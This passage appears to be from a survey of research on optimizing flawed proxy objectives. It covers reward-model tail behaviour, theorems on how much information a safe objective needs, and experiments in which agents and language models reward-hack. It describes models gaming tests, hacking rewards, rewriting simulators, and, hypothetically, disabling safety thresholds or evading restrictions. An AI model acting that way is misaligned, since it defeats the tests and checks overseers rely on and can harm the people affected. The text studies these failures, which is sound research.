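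### When the proxy favours harmful options

In the example with good and bad options, thin tails helped because the good options had a head start of 2 in the score. If the harmful options have the head start, thin tails favor them instead. In *An unethical optimization principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) studied this case for an AI that searches for the most profitable business strategy.

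Beale and colleagues give the example of insurance pricing. A British newspaper had reported that several car insurers quoted higher premiums to a fictitious "Mohammed Smith" than to a "John Smith" with identical details. An AI that maximizes expected profit may favor such a strategy if its estimate leaves out the fines, lawsuits and boycotts that could follow. Beale and colleagues assume that unethical strategies earn as much as ethical ones once these hidden costs are counted. The apparent returns of unethical strategies, which leave the costs out, are therefore higher on average by an amount Δ. Because the hidden costs vary, these apparent returns also have a larger standard deviation, by a factor of 1 + γ.

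Let η be the fraction of strategies that are unethical and p the probability that the AI chooses one. Beale and colleagues define the *unethical odds ratio* as

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)],

which compares the AI's odds of an unethical choice with those of a random pick. If 5% of strategies are unethical and Υ is 10, the AI chooses one about 35% of the time.

They then let the number of strategies grow. If returns follow a bell curve, any advantage in Δ or γ makes Υ grow without limit, so an unethical choice becomes almost certain however few unethical strategies there are. If returns follow a power law, where the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−ν), the ratio settles at

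Υ* = (1 + γ)^ν.

The formula holds because an unethical strategy's return exceeds a large value x whenever an ordinary return would exceed x/(1 + γ), which is (1 + γ)^ν times as likely as an ordinary return exceeding x. The fixed bonus Δ drops out because it is negligible compared with returns this large.

Suppose 1% of strategies are unethical, γ is 0.2 and Δ is zero. With a power law and ν = 7, the probability of an unethical choice levels off at about 3.5%. With a bell curve, unethical strategies make up about 4% of those that score more than three standard deviations above the mean, 35% of those above five and 96% of those above seven. But only about one strategy in 35 billion scores above seven, so the pool may have to be extremely large before an unethical choice is nearly certain.

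Heavy tails reduce the danger here, although they caused the trouble in the earlier results. Both effects occur because thin tails magnify any systematic difference between two groups of options, while heavy tails make it matter little. Whether heavy tails help therefore depends on which group the proxy favours.

The weak point of the principle is the assumption that gives unethical strategies their advantage. If they also tended to earn less before any penalty, the advantage could vanish. The assumption seems reasonable for business, where people are tempted to cheat because it pays. Beale and colleagues also suggest that regulators use the principle by inspecting the top-scoring strategies first, since these will contain more than their share of unethical ones.

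### How heavy the tails are in learned reward models

Language models provide a direct test of the pool picture. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers to a question, a second network called the *reward model* scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. The reward model, usually trained on human judgments, is the proxy, and n is the size of the pool.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random text fragments, and used the medium-sized model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The small model's scores on random text looked like a bell curve, as did the medium-sized model's scores on the chat model's texts. The medium-sized model's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found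 no enormous scores.

This suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. Kwa and colleagues could measure only the score, not the error within it, and no search could cover all possible strings. Earlier experiments had also found overoptimization in reward models, which light-tailed error shouldn't cause if it is independent of value. Their explanation is that error and value are dependent, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make the answers worse. Their result also implies that penalties that keep a policy near a baseline can't guarantee good outcomes if the error is heavy-tailed.

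Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found evidence of such a dependence. They used mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and had six reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but for most of the reward models, the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

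This is enough to turn a larger pool into a disadvantage, even with bell curves. In a small pool, the higher average of the correct answers decides the outcome. In a large one, the wider spread of the wrong answers does, and in theory the chance of picking a correct answer eventually falls to zero, well below that of a random pick. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at a pool size of about

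n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, it is about 270,000. A small misjudgment of the spread can therefore make a dangerous pool look safe. In the real data, accuracy kept improving with n in some settings and rose and then fell in others.

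The tail can also differ between prompts, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models it separately for each one. A reward model may be safe to optimize on some kinds of requests but not on others.

All these measurements concern text that stays the same whatever score it gets. A system with more influence can change the people or things its performance depends on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that such feedback loops may create heavy tails. They simulated a recommender whose user drifts towards whatever content it has shown, and gave it a proxy that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy and the goal correlated at about 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates why a good correlation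 on a fixed test is weak evidence about a system that can change what it is tested on.

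## How much an objective must specify to be safe

Designers can improve a proxy by adding information about what people want, for example by collecting more human judgments. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examined how much information a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They measure this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. They prove that under certain conditions the number of bits required is enormous.

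Their results concern *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. Someone who wants a cure for cancer but doesn't know how to find one needs an objective like this, because it rewards the cure whatever method the agent uses. The results don't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as one that rewards an AI for copying what people do.

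### An ignorant agent and a misdirected one

In the model, an agent picks a *policy*, a complete plan of action, and the environment determines the outcome, sometimes partly by chance. Each outcome has a true value between −1 and 1. The agent knows how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others that have no information about what people want. One of them doesn't know how the environment works either, so it has to pick a policy blindly. The best result it can expect is the "contemporary value", V₀. An untrained robot, for instance, would fall over and stay on the floor, which would be useless but would leave the world much as it was.

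The other agent knows exactly where each policy leads but pursues an arbitrary goal. The best result to expect from it is the "primordial value", V̄. If a superintelligent robot maximized a randomly generated score, the resulting world might look nothing like the one people know. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is far above it. They set a safety threshold V† between the two and call any expected result below it catastrophic. Such a result can still be far from the worst possible one.

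Marklund and colleagues' main example is an agent that writes and maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it does now. Random changes would probably do little damage, since the agent needs some skill just to get a change accepted. But suppose a competent agent has a proxy objective that rewards it for reducing outages and for passing regular simulation tests of the software. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then rewrites the simulator so that the software still passes. The outage count falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designers could rule out either trick once they knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

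### The minimum number of bits

The theorem depends on how likely the agent is to be able to bring about a given outcome. Let p be this chance for the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let t be the safety threshold V†, and let q be V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the misdirected agent's results. If the expected result is at least t, then

I(V; U) ≥ (1/p) × D(t ‖ q), where

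D(t ‖ q) = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

I(V; U) is the *mutual information* between the intended objective V and the proxy U, meaning the number of bits of information the proxy contains about what people want. If the proxy contains fewer bits than the formula requires, the expected result of maximizing it is catastrophic.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, q is 0.01 and the agent can attain any given outcome with probability p = 0.000001, or one in a million. Then D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), which is about 2.33. Dividing D by p gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits.

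A simple case shows where this number comes from. Suppose every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and only 1% are worth 1. The agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can attain, which takes about a million entries on average. The designers don't know where it will stop, so about half of those entries have to be good, compared with 1% by chance. Raising an entry's chance of being good from 1% to 50% takes about 2.33 bits, and the designers have to do this for about a million entries. Marklund and colleagues compare the list to a contingency plan, with further safe outcomes in case the earlier ones turn out to be impossible.

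The 2.3 million bits come to about 290 kilobytes, less than the text of a typical novel. But a person who chooses between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million such choices. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the grid agent. An outcome there is a full record of everything the agent will observe, including requests, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These numbers are rough guesses, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

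### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would give no information about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad. People generalize better than this, and so do AI systems.

A second theorem allows for some generalization by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of attaining some outcome in the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

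That seems plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones. Suppose each group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent then has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to attain at least one outcome in a given group, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. With a million outcomes per group, it falls below 4 bits. But broad groups are less likely to contain only outcomes of equal value. "Every customer has electricity all year" covers a vast number of outcomes, including some in which the agent has disabled the safety thresholds and only luck has prevented an outage so far.

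The model also assumes that the designers write the proxy knowing nothing about the environment beyond what their own preferences reveal. Real designers know a lot about what is possible and can concentrate on that. If they could narrow the list of outcomes until one in a thousand was attainable, they too would need only about 2,300 bits. But a very capable agent may be able to attain outcomes that its designers had dismissed as impossible. The theorem further assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether it is attainable, which might make the bound too high or too low for the real world.

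Designers may not have to supply all the information by hand either. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a blog post, discusses whether some prominent AI safety researchers should now think alignment is easier than they expected, since GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and act within moral constraints fairly well. A model trained on a large share of human writing has probably absorbed far more than 2.3 million bits about what people want. But the theorem applies only to the information in the objective that the agent maximizes. An agent could know that people dislike blackouts and still maximize a proxy that leaves them out.

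Two further assumptions are that the agent maximizes its proxy exactly and that the proxy never changes. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, so a deployed system isn't explicitly maximizing anything. They leave open when such systems are safe. They also expect that an agent could do better if it kept learning what people want, by asking them or getting feedback as it acts. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) warn that this learning can itself amount to maximizing another proxy. For example, continual training on human feedback can lead to maximizing long-term human approval.

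### Knowledge and reach

An agent can become more powerful by learning what its options lead to or by gaining new options. The theorem is about the first way. The ignorant agent and the capable one choose from the same policies, but only the capable one knows where each policy leads. This is closest to increasing an agent's search strength while keeping its options fixed.

Making more outcomes attainable actually lowers the minimum:

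| Chance of attaining the most attainable outcome | Minimum bits for a safe proxy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 2.3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 |
| Certain | 2.3 |

If the agent could attain every outcome, the designers wouldn't need a contingency plan, because the agent could always bring about its top-ranked outcome. Unlimited reach still isn't necessarily safe, since the formula gives only a minimum number of bits, and a proxy can contain many more and be dangerous. But the theorem doesn't show that wider reach is dangerous by itself.

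An example in an earlier paper by the same authors, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), comes closer to showing this. An agent moves between three states. In the ordinary state it earns nothing, but it can try to reach a second state. There it loses 1 per step, but this is the only way to the third state, where it earns a large reward before returning to the ordinary state. Suppose the reward is 100 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state has a 1% chance of success. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

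Suppose the proxy scores two of the states correctly but gives the second state 5 instead of −1. If the agent has to move on from the second state, it earns the most by completing the cycle, and people get the best possible result. If it can also stay there, it can collect 5 per step on the proxy instead of about 1.03, so it stays forever and earns −1 per step on the intended objective, the worst possible average. Adding the option to stay changes the result from the best to the worst, even though the proxy is the same and the agent knows its environment perfectly in both cases.

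AI systems can easily make this kind of error when they learn from human choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and only want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards from choices would still infer that the person wants vegetables for their own sake. The example also shows that counting the bits an objective specifies isn't enough to tell whether it is safe, because a small error in the wrong place can cause all the harm.

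### Goldilocks' Law

A proxy with too few bits can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. Marklund and colleagues model this with an agent that must stay close to ignorant behavior. The agent starts by picking at random among the best ignorant policies, then reweights each policy's probability in proportion to e^(λU), where U is the policy's expected proxy score and λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the proxy has no effect, and as λ grows the agent more strongly favors the policies with the highest scores.

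They prove that for any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with at most that many bits and a λ above zero for which the expected result is better than V₀. This result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, requires only that the best ignorant policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy that is mostly random noise plus a small multiple of the true value. The noise favors no policy on average, so a slight increase in pressure shifts the agent towards the better ones.

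An invented example for the grid shows how the benefit can turn into harm. Suppose there are 1,000 policies that an ignorant agent can't tell apart. 899 policies change very little and have a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.5. Another 100 improve maintenance and have a proxy score and true value of 1. The last disables the safety thresholds and has a proxy score of 2 and a true value of 0.

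| Pressure λ | Average proxy score | Average true value | Chance of disabled thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 12% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.63 | 32% |
| 5 | 1.56 | 0.40 | 58% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 99.5% |

Moderate pressure makes the hundred maintenance policies more likely, but strong pressure leads the agent to the one policy that scores higher, which is disabling the thresholds. Even at λ = 3, where the average result is close to its best, the agent disables the thresholds about one time in eight. An average result better than the starting point can therefore hide a risk that nobody would accept for a real grid.

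Goldilocks' Law establishes that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it doesn't guarantee a safe level of pressure for every proxy. If a proxy ranked ordinary policies in the wrong order, even slight pressure would do harm. The law also doesn't specify which λ developers should use. According to Marklund and colleagues, developers already limit pressure when they keep a model close to its original behavior during training or stop training early.

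### One dangerous level of power, or one for each goal

Kovarik and colleagues study a much stronger hypothesis, that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call this *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* and take no position on whether it is true.

The companion blog post *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two versions of claims like this. The *weak* version holds that virtually every goal would cause extinction if optimized enough, though the amount of optimization required may differ from goal to goal. The *uniform* version holds that there is a single amount of optimization beyond which virtually every goal would cause extinction.

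The same distinction applies to milder harms. With the earlier proxy U = x and intended objective V = x − x²/100, any x above 100 is worse than doing nothing. For a different task, where the intended objective is V = x − x²/10,000, the same proxy is much more accurate, and x can reach 10,000 before the result is worse than doing nothing. The smaller the term that the proxy leaves out, the further the agent can safely go. Every such task has a dangerous level of power, but no single level is dangerous for all of them. If only the weak version holds, designers can safely use more power by improving the proxy. Under the uniform version, improving the proxy would be almost useless beyond a certain level of power, unless designers could make it practically perfect.

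The mathematical results differ in the same way:

| Result | Which proxies | How much power | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of bits | All with too few bits | Complete knowledge of the environment | Below the safety threshold |
| Goldilocks' Law | Some, with any number of bits | Some limited pressure | Better than the starting point |
| Limits of accuracy tests | Some that pass the test | Pressure without limit | Falls to the lowest possible value |

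The theorem about the minimum number of bits resembles the uniform version, since one level of power is too much for every proxy with fewer bits than the minimum. But that level is complete knowledge, and the theorem doesn't show how much less knowledge would be safe. Its result is also an average over possible environments and preferences, so a particular proxy could turn out well by luck.

The last row refers to a theorem by Cross and colleagues. Designers in their model test a proxy on randomly chosen states of the world and accept it if it rarely differs from the true value by more than a small tolerance. However strict the test, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst possible state as optimization pressure grows without limit. The proof adds a very narrow spike to the proxy at the worst state, which random tests will almost always miss but a strong enough maximizer will find.

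They illustrate a simpler version with a railway junction that has two switches and therefore four settings. A proxy can score three settings correctly but give its highest score to the fourth, a setting that makes two trains crash. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, and one wrong score can still be enough to cause a crash. As in the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, a more powerful agent has the same options and just concentrates more on the highest-scoring ones.

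### Why a proof of extinction is hard to get

None of these theorems establishes Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Kovarik and colleagues set out a typical argument for it. People can't specify their values perfectly, and an agent with a wrong goal has reason to take the world apart for resources, even though people need that world to survive. A sufficiently powerful agent can get around restrictions by persuading people, building other agents, disabling the restrictions or doing something nobody foresaw.

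They then ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test this argument. It couldn't treat "human" or "harm" as basic concepts, because part of the argument is that such things are hard to define. The agent would have to be able to alter or dismantle almost anything, and some outcomes would have to represent human extinction. The model would also have to include at least one of the ways around restrictions. Its makers would have to aim for a reasonably accurate picture of the world, and experts would have to be able to work out the best strategies.

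The model of Marklund and colleagues doesn't meet these conditions, since it assigns a value to each outcome directly and has no resources to take or restrictions to evade. Its theorem concerns how much information a safe proxy needs, not how an agent would cause harm. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that met all the conditions would be too complicated to analyze. Testing the full hypothesis by experiment might require building the systems whose danger is in question. Kovarik and colleagues still think researchers could divide the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model.

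## Experiments that strengthen the agent and keep the objective fixed

The agents in these theorems always find the option that scores highest, whereas real AI systems have to learn. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. If the reward has a flaw, the agent may learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Researchers can test whether more power leads to worse results by training increasingly strong agents on the same flawed reward.

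### Nine flawed proxies in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study of this kind, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulations: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river shooting at enemies. They wrote nine plausible but flawed proxies, trained agents on the proxies alone, and scored them on both the proxy and the intended objective. Their main measure of power was the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

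| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Intended objective falls? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | – |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
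| Riverraid | Penalizes jerky movement too little | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to worse results, four of them suddenly. Pan and colleagues call the sudden cases *phase transitions*, in which the agent switches to a different kind of behavior at some threshold of capability and performance on the intended objective drops sharply. They chose the proxies themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

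Some of the five are also more debatable than others. In the insulin simulation, larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin to do it. Pan and colleagues judged the agents by the expected cost to a poorer patient, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. They found the larger agents' treatment more expensive, though a patient with good insurance might prefer it.

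### Cars that never merge

The clearest phase transition occurred in a simulation of a ramp joining a highway. The agent controls a self-driving car that has to merge from the ramp among simulated human drivers. The intended objective is mainly a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed, which sounds similar.

Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the cars on the highway slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the self-driving car on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to brake. Highway cars greatly outnumber cars on the ramp, so the average speed went up. In an invented example, if one car in twenty stops while the other nineteen speed up from 20 to 25 meters per second, the average rises from 20 to 23.75. But the passengers in the stopped car were stuck, and the average commute got much longer.

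Stopping a car is presumably no harder than merging, so the smaller networks could have stopped too but never learned that doing so increased their reward. If so, the larger networks did worse because they were better at searching, not because they had more options.

The COVID-19 agent that ignored political cost shows a similar shift. Larger networks tightened social distancing rules earlier, before intensive care units began to fill. This kept both illness and the average strictness of the rules low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because strict rules without visible signs of danger may cause unrest.

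A developer who extrapolated from the smaller agents would have missed these shifts. Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each new agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Checking that the proxy correlates with the intended objective wouldn't have been enough either. Among the tested cases, the correlation was negative only for the proxy that rewarded speed instead of short commutes. In the others it was positive, and it was still high for fully trained agents, though lower than for agents early in training.

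### Finer control with the same network

A larger network makes an agent more skilled but leaves its available actions unchanged. To vary the actions, Pan and colleagues kept the network at one size in the traffic simulation and rounded each acceleration the agent chose to the nearest multiple of a step size, which they varied. With a step of 1, the agent can choose 0, 1 or 2. With a step of 0.5, it can also choose 0.5 or 1.5. As the steps became finer, the proxy score stayed roughly constant and the score on the intended objective fell.

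This experiment comes closest to the outage system's promotion, because the agent gets more options while its network size and proxy stay the same. The flat proxy score is puzzling, though, because the outage system gives up good service for a much better count, while this agent gained almost nothing. Perhaps many driving policies earn about the same proxy score, and finer control lets the agent reach more of the harmful ones. In the budget model, too, the last reductions in an omitted feature barely raised the proxy. Or perhaps learning went differently, since Pan and colleagues presumably trained a separate agent for each step size. One simulation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

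Better information had a similar but weaker effect. When the COVID-19 agent could see the results of more random tests, its proxy score hardly changed and its score on the intended objective fell slightly.

Riverraid is the main counterexample. The intended objective was the game score, which normally comes from shooting enemies, but one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so they mostly did better on both the proxy and the game score. However, a few agents found a bug that holds the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running, which is an ideal way to survive without shooting.

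The other Riverraid proxy shows that the effect can depend on how the agent is strengthened. Larger networks did no harm with this proxy. With longer training, the proxy and intended scores both rose at first, but then the intended score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

With language models, researchers can optimize against a proxy by gradually increasing amounts and measure how the results change along the way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments of enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy,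 using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

They measured how far optimization had moved the language model from its original behavior by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the gold score starts at zero, it follows

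R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The α term is the initial gain, and the β term is the loss that eventually overtakes it. In best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the first formula gives the gold score for any pool size. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

| Pool size n | Distance d | Gold score R |
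|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Under the best-of-n formula, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

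"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less as optimization increased.

Making the language model itself larger had much less effect than Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

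The gold score is itself the output of a model, so the curves measure how a small reward model departs from a large one. They leave out any difference between the large model and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that, unlike theirs, can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to find out how much pressure a given amount of data can support. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

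√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Data raises this limit very slowly. Leaving constants aside, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, so a hundred times as much data adds only about a quarter to the attainable gain.

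### Whether larger language models hack more

Newer experiments that train language models of several sizes on the same flawed reward disagree even about the direction of the effect.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. A model could, for example, return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward looked only at the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. The share of responses that hacked the reward was:

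| Parameters | Programming (Qwen2.5) | Image questions (Qwen3-VL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or 2 billion | 8% | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | – | 33.2% |
| 7 or 8 billion | 48% | 19.1% |
| 14 billion | 65% | – |
| 32 billion | – | 18.3% |

The trends are probably opposite because the two hacks differ in difficulty. Fooling a test suite takes some skill, so the smallest model rarely managed it. Any model can refuse a question, but a larger one is better at answering it properly instead. If this is right, more ability would increase hacking when it helps more with the hack than with the task.

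Despite the falling trend, a judge model rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers as worse after reinforcement learning on this reward than before it. The effect of model size also depended on the training algorithm. When Yao and colleagues gave a large bonus for one exact refusal phrase, the hacking rate under DAPO fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, but under RLOO it stayed at 67–68%.

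The results for longer training are more consistent. In the programming experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49% after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied when this kind of takeover happens, using 325 training runs on programming problems. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. Models that hacked more before training didn't always reach onset sooner. Giving a model more attempts at each problem could make onset earlier, because a rare hack is then more likely to turn up and earn a reward. Thinking before answering may also lead models to hack sooner. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) planted a bonus for the word "absolutely", and models that reasoned first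 exploited it sooner, though models that didn't reason also ended up using the word almost as often as possible.

Deng and colleagues also found that the onset is fairly predictable. They fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model to within about 11%. Some sudden shifts may therefore be easier to predict than those Pan and colleagues saw, at least when researchers already know the loophole and can watch a smaller model exploit it.

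### Comparing finished models

Experiments on finished commercial models are harder to interpret. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models software problems whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, which performed best on the original problems, cheated on 76% of one set and 54% of another. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate on an easier set of problems from 92% to 1%.

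*EvilGenie* (2025) also found less hacking among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks. Two later studies give this possibility some support. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models, those that almost never hacked on standard tasks hacked more on harder versions. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), hacking rose with difficulty for most of the five models tested. However, the models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) hacked less on a harder set of programming problems, probably because the hacks were harder to carry out.

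*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 software projects, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, and the stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but a weak model can also produce a gap by trying to build a working system and failing. Some cases were plainly hacks, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. The gap also grew with the size of the project, by about 27 percentage points in the worst cases for every tenfold increase in code.

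Commercial models differ in much more than capability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that comparisons between them don't separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of its training, its prompts or the choice of tasks, and it draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale.

### When training changes the agent too

The training experiments fix the reward, but not necessarily what the agent values. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's network, so a larger or longer-trained agent may have learned a different objective as well as better ways to pursue the old one. These experiments therefore can't fully distinguish the effects of an unchanged proxy from those of changed values, which an engineer might suspect after a promotion.

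Beigi and colleagues found signs of a broader change in their model. As it learned to exploit the tests, it also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Switching to the correct reward cut its hacking from 40% to 3% of attempts, but when the flawed reward returned, the model needed only 22 steps to reach sustained hacking, compared with 164 the first time. This faster return shows that the model retained a capability, but not necessarily a value, and the link between hacking and misaligned answers is only a correlation.

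Thaman compared two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, hacked in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement, did so in 13.9%. The rest of their training differed too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it increases only the number of answers to choose from, leaving the language model and the reward model unchanged. The fall in Gao and colleagues' gold score under best-of-n is therefore the cleanest evidence here that stronger selection for an unchanged proxy can make results worse.

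Letting a trained model work harder on a task comes close to strengthening the agent while keeping the objective fixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort led to more exploits across frontier models. The experiments couldn't separate the effect of hacks that training had rewarded from the effect of the general style of reasoning that such training produces. In SpecBench, longer search didn't close the gap between results on visible and hidden tests, and it often made the worst cases worse. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised honest success from 80% to 83% on average and cheating from 33% to 38%.

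## Language models given wider access or more authority

A language model's parameters, or weights, normally stay fixed after training. A company can then use the same model to answer questions, operate a computer or play a ministry in a simulated government. If the model behaves worse with more access, retraining can't be the reason, so comparing its behavior across these uses is a nearly direct test of what more power does to an unchanged system.

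A model's behavior also depends on its context, which is all the text it has as input when it acts. Wider access usually changes that text, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of power. A prompt that makes the model head of a secret police might bring out what it has learned from novels about secret police, even if the role gives it no new options. The context also includes the record of the model's own actions, so a model can behave differently at the end of a long task than at the start, even with the same weights.

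### How much authority an agent holds

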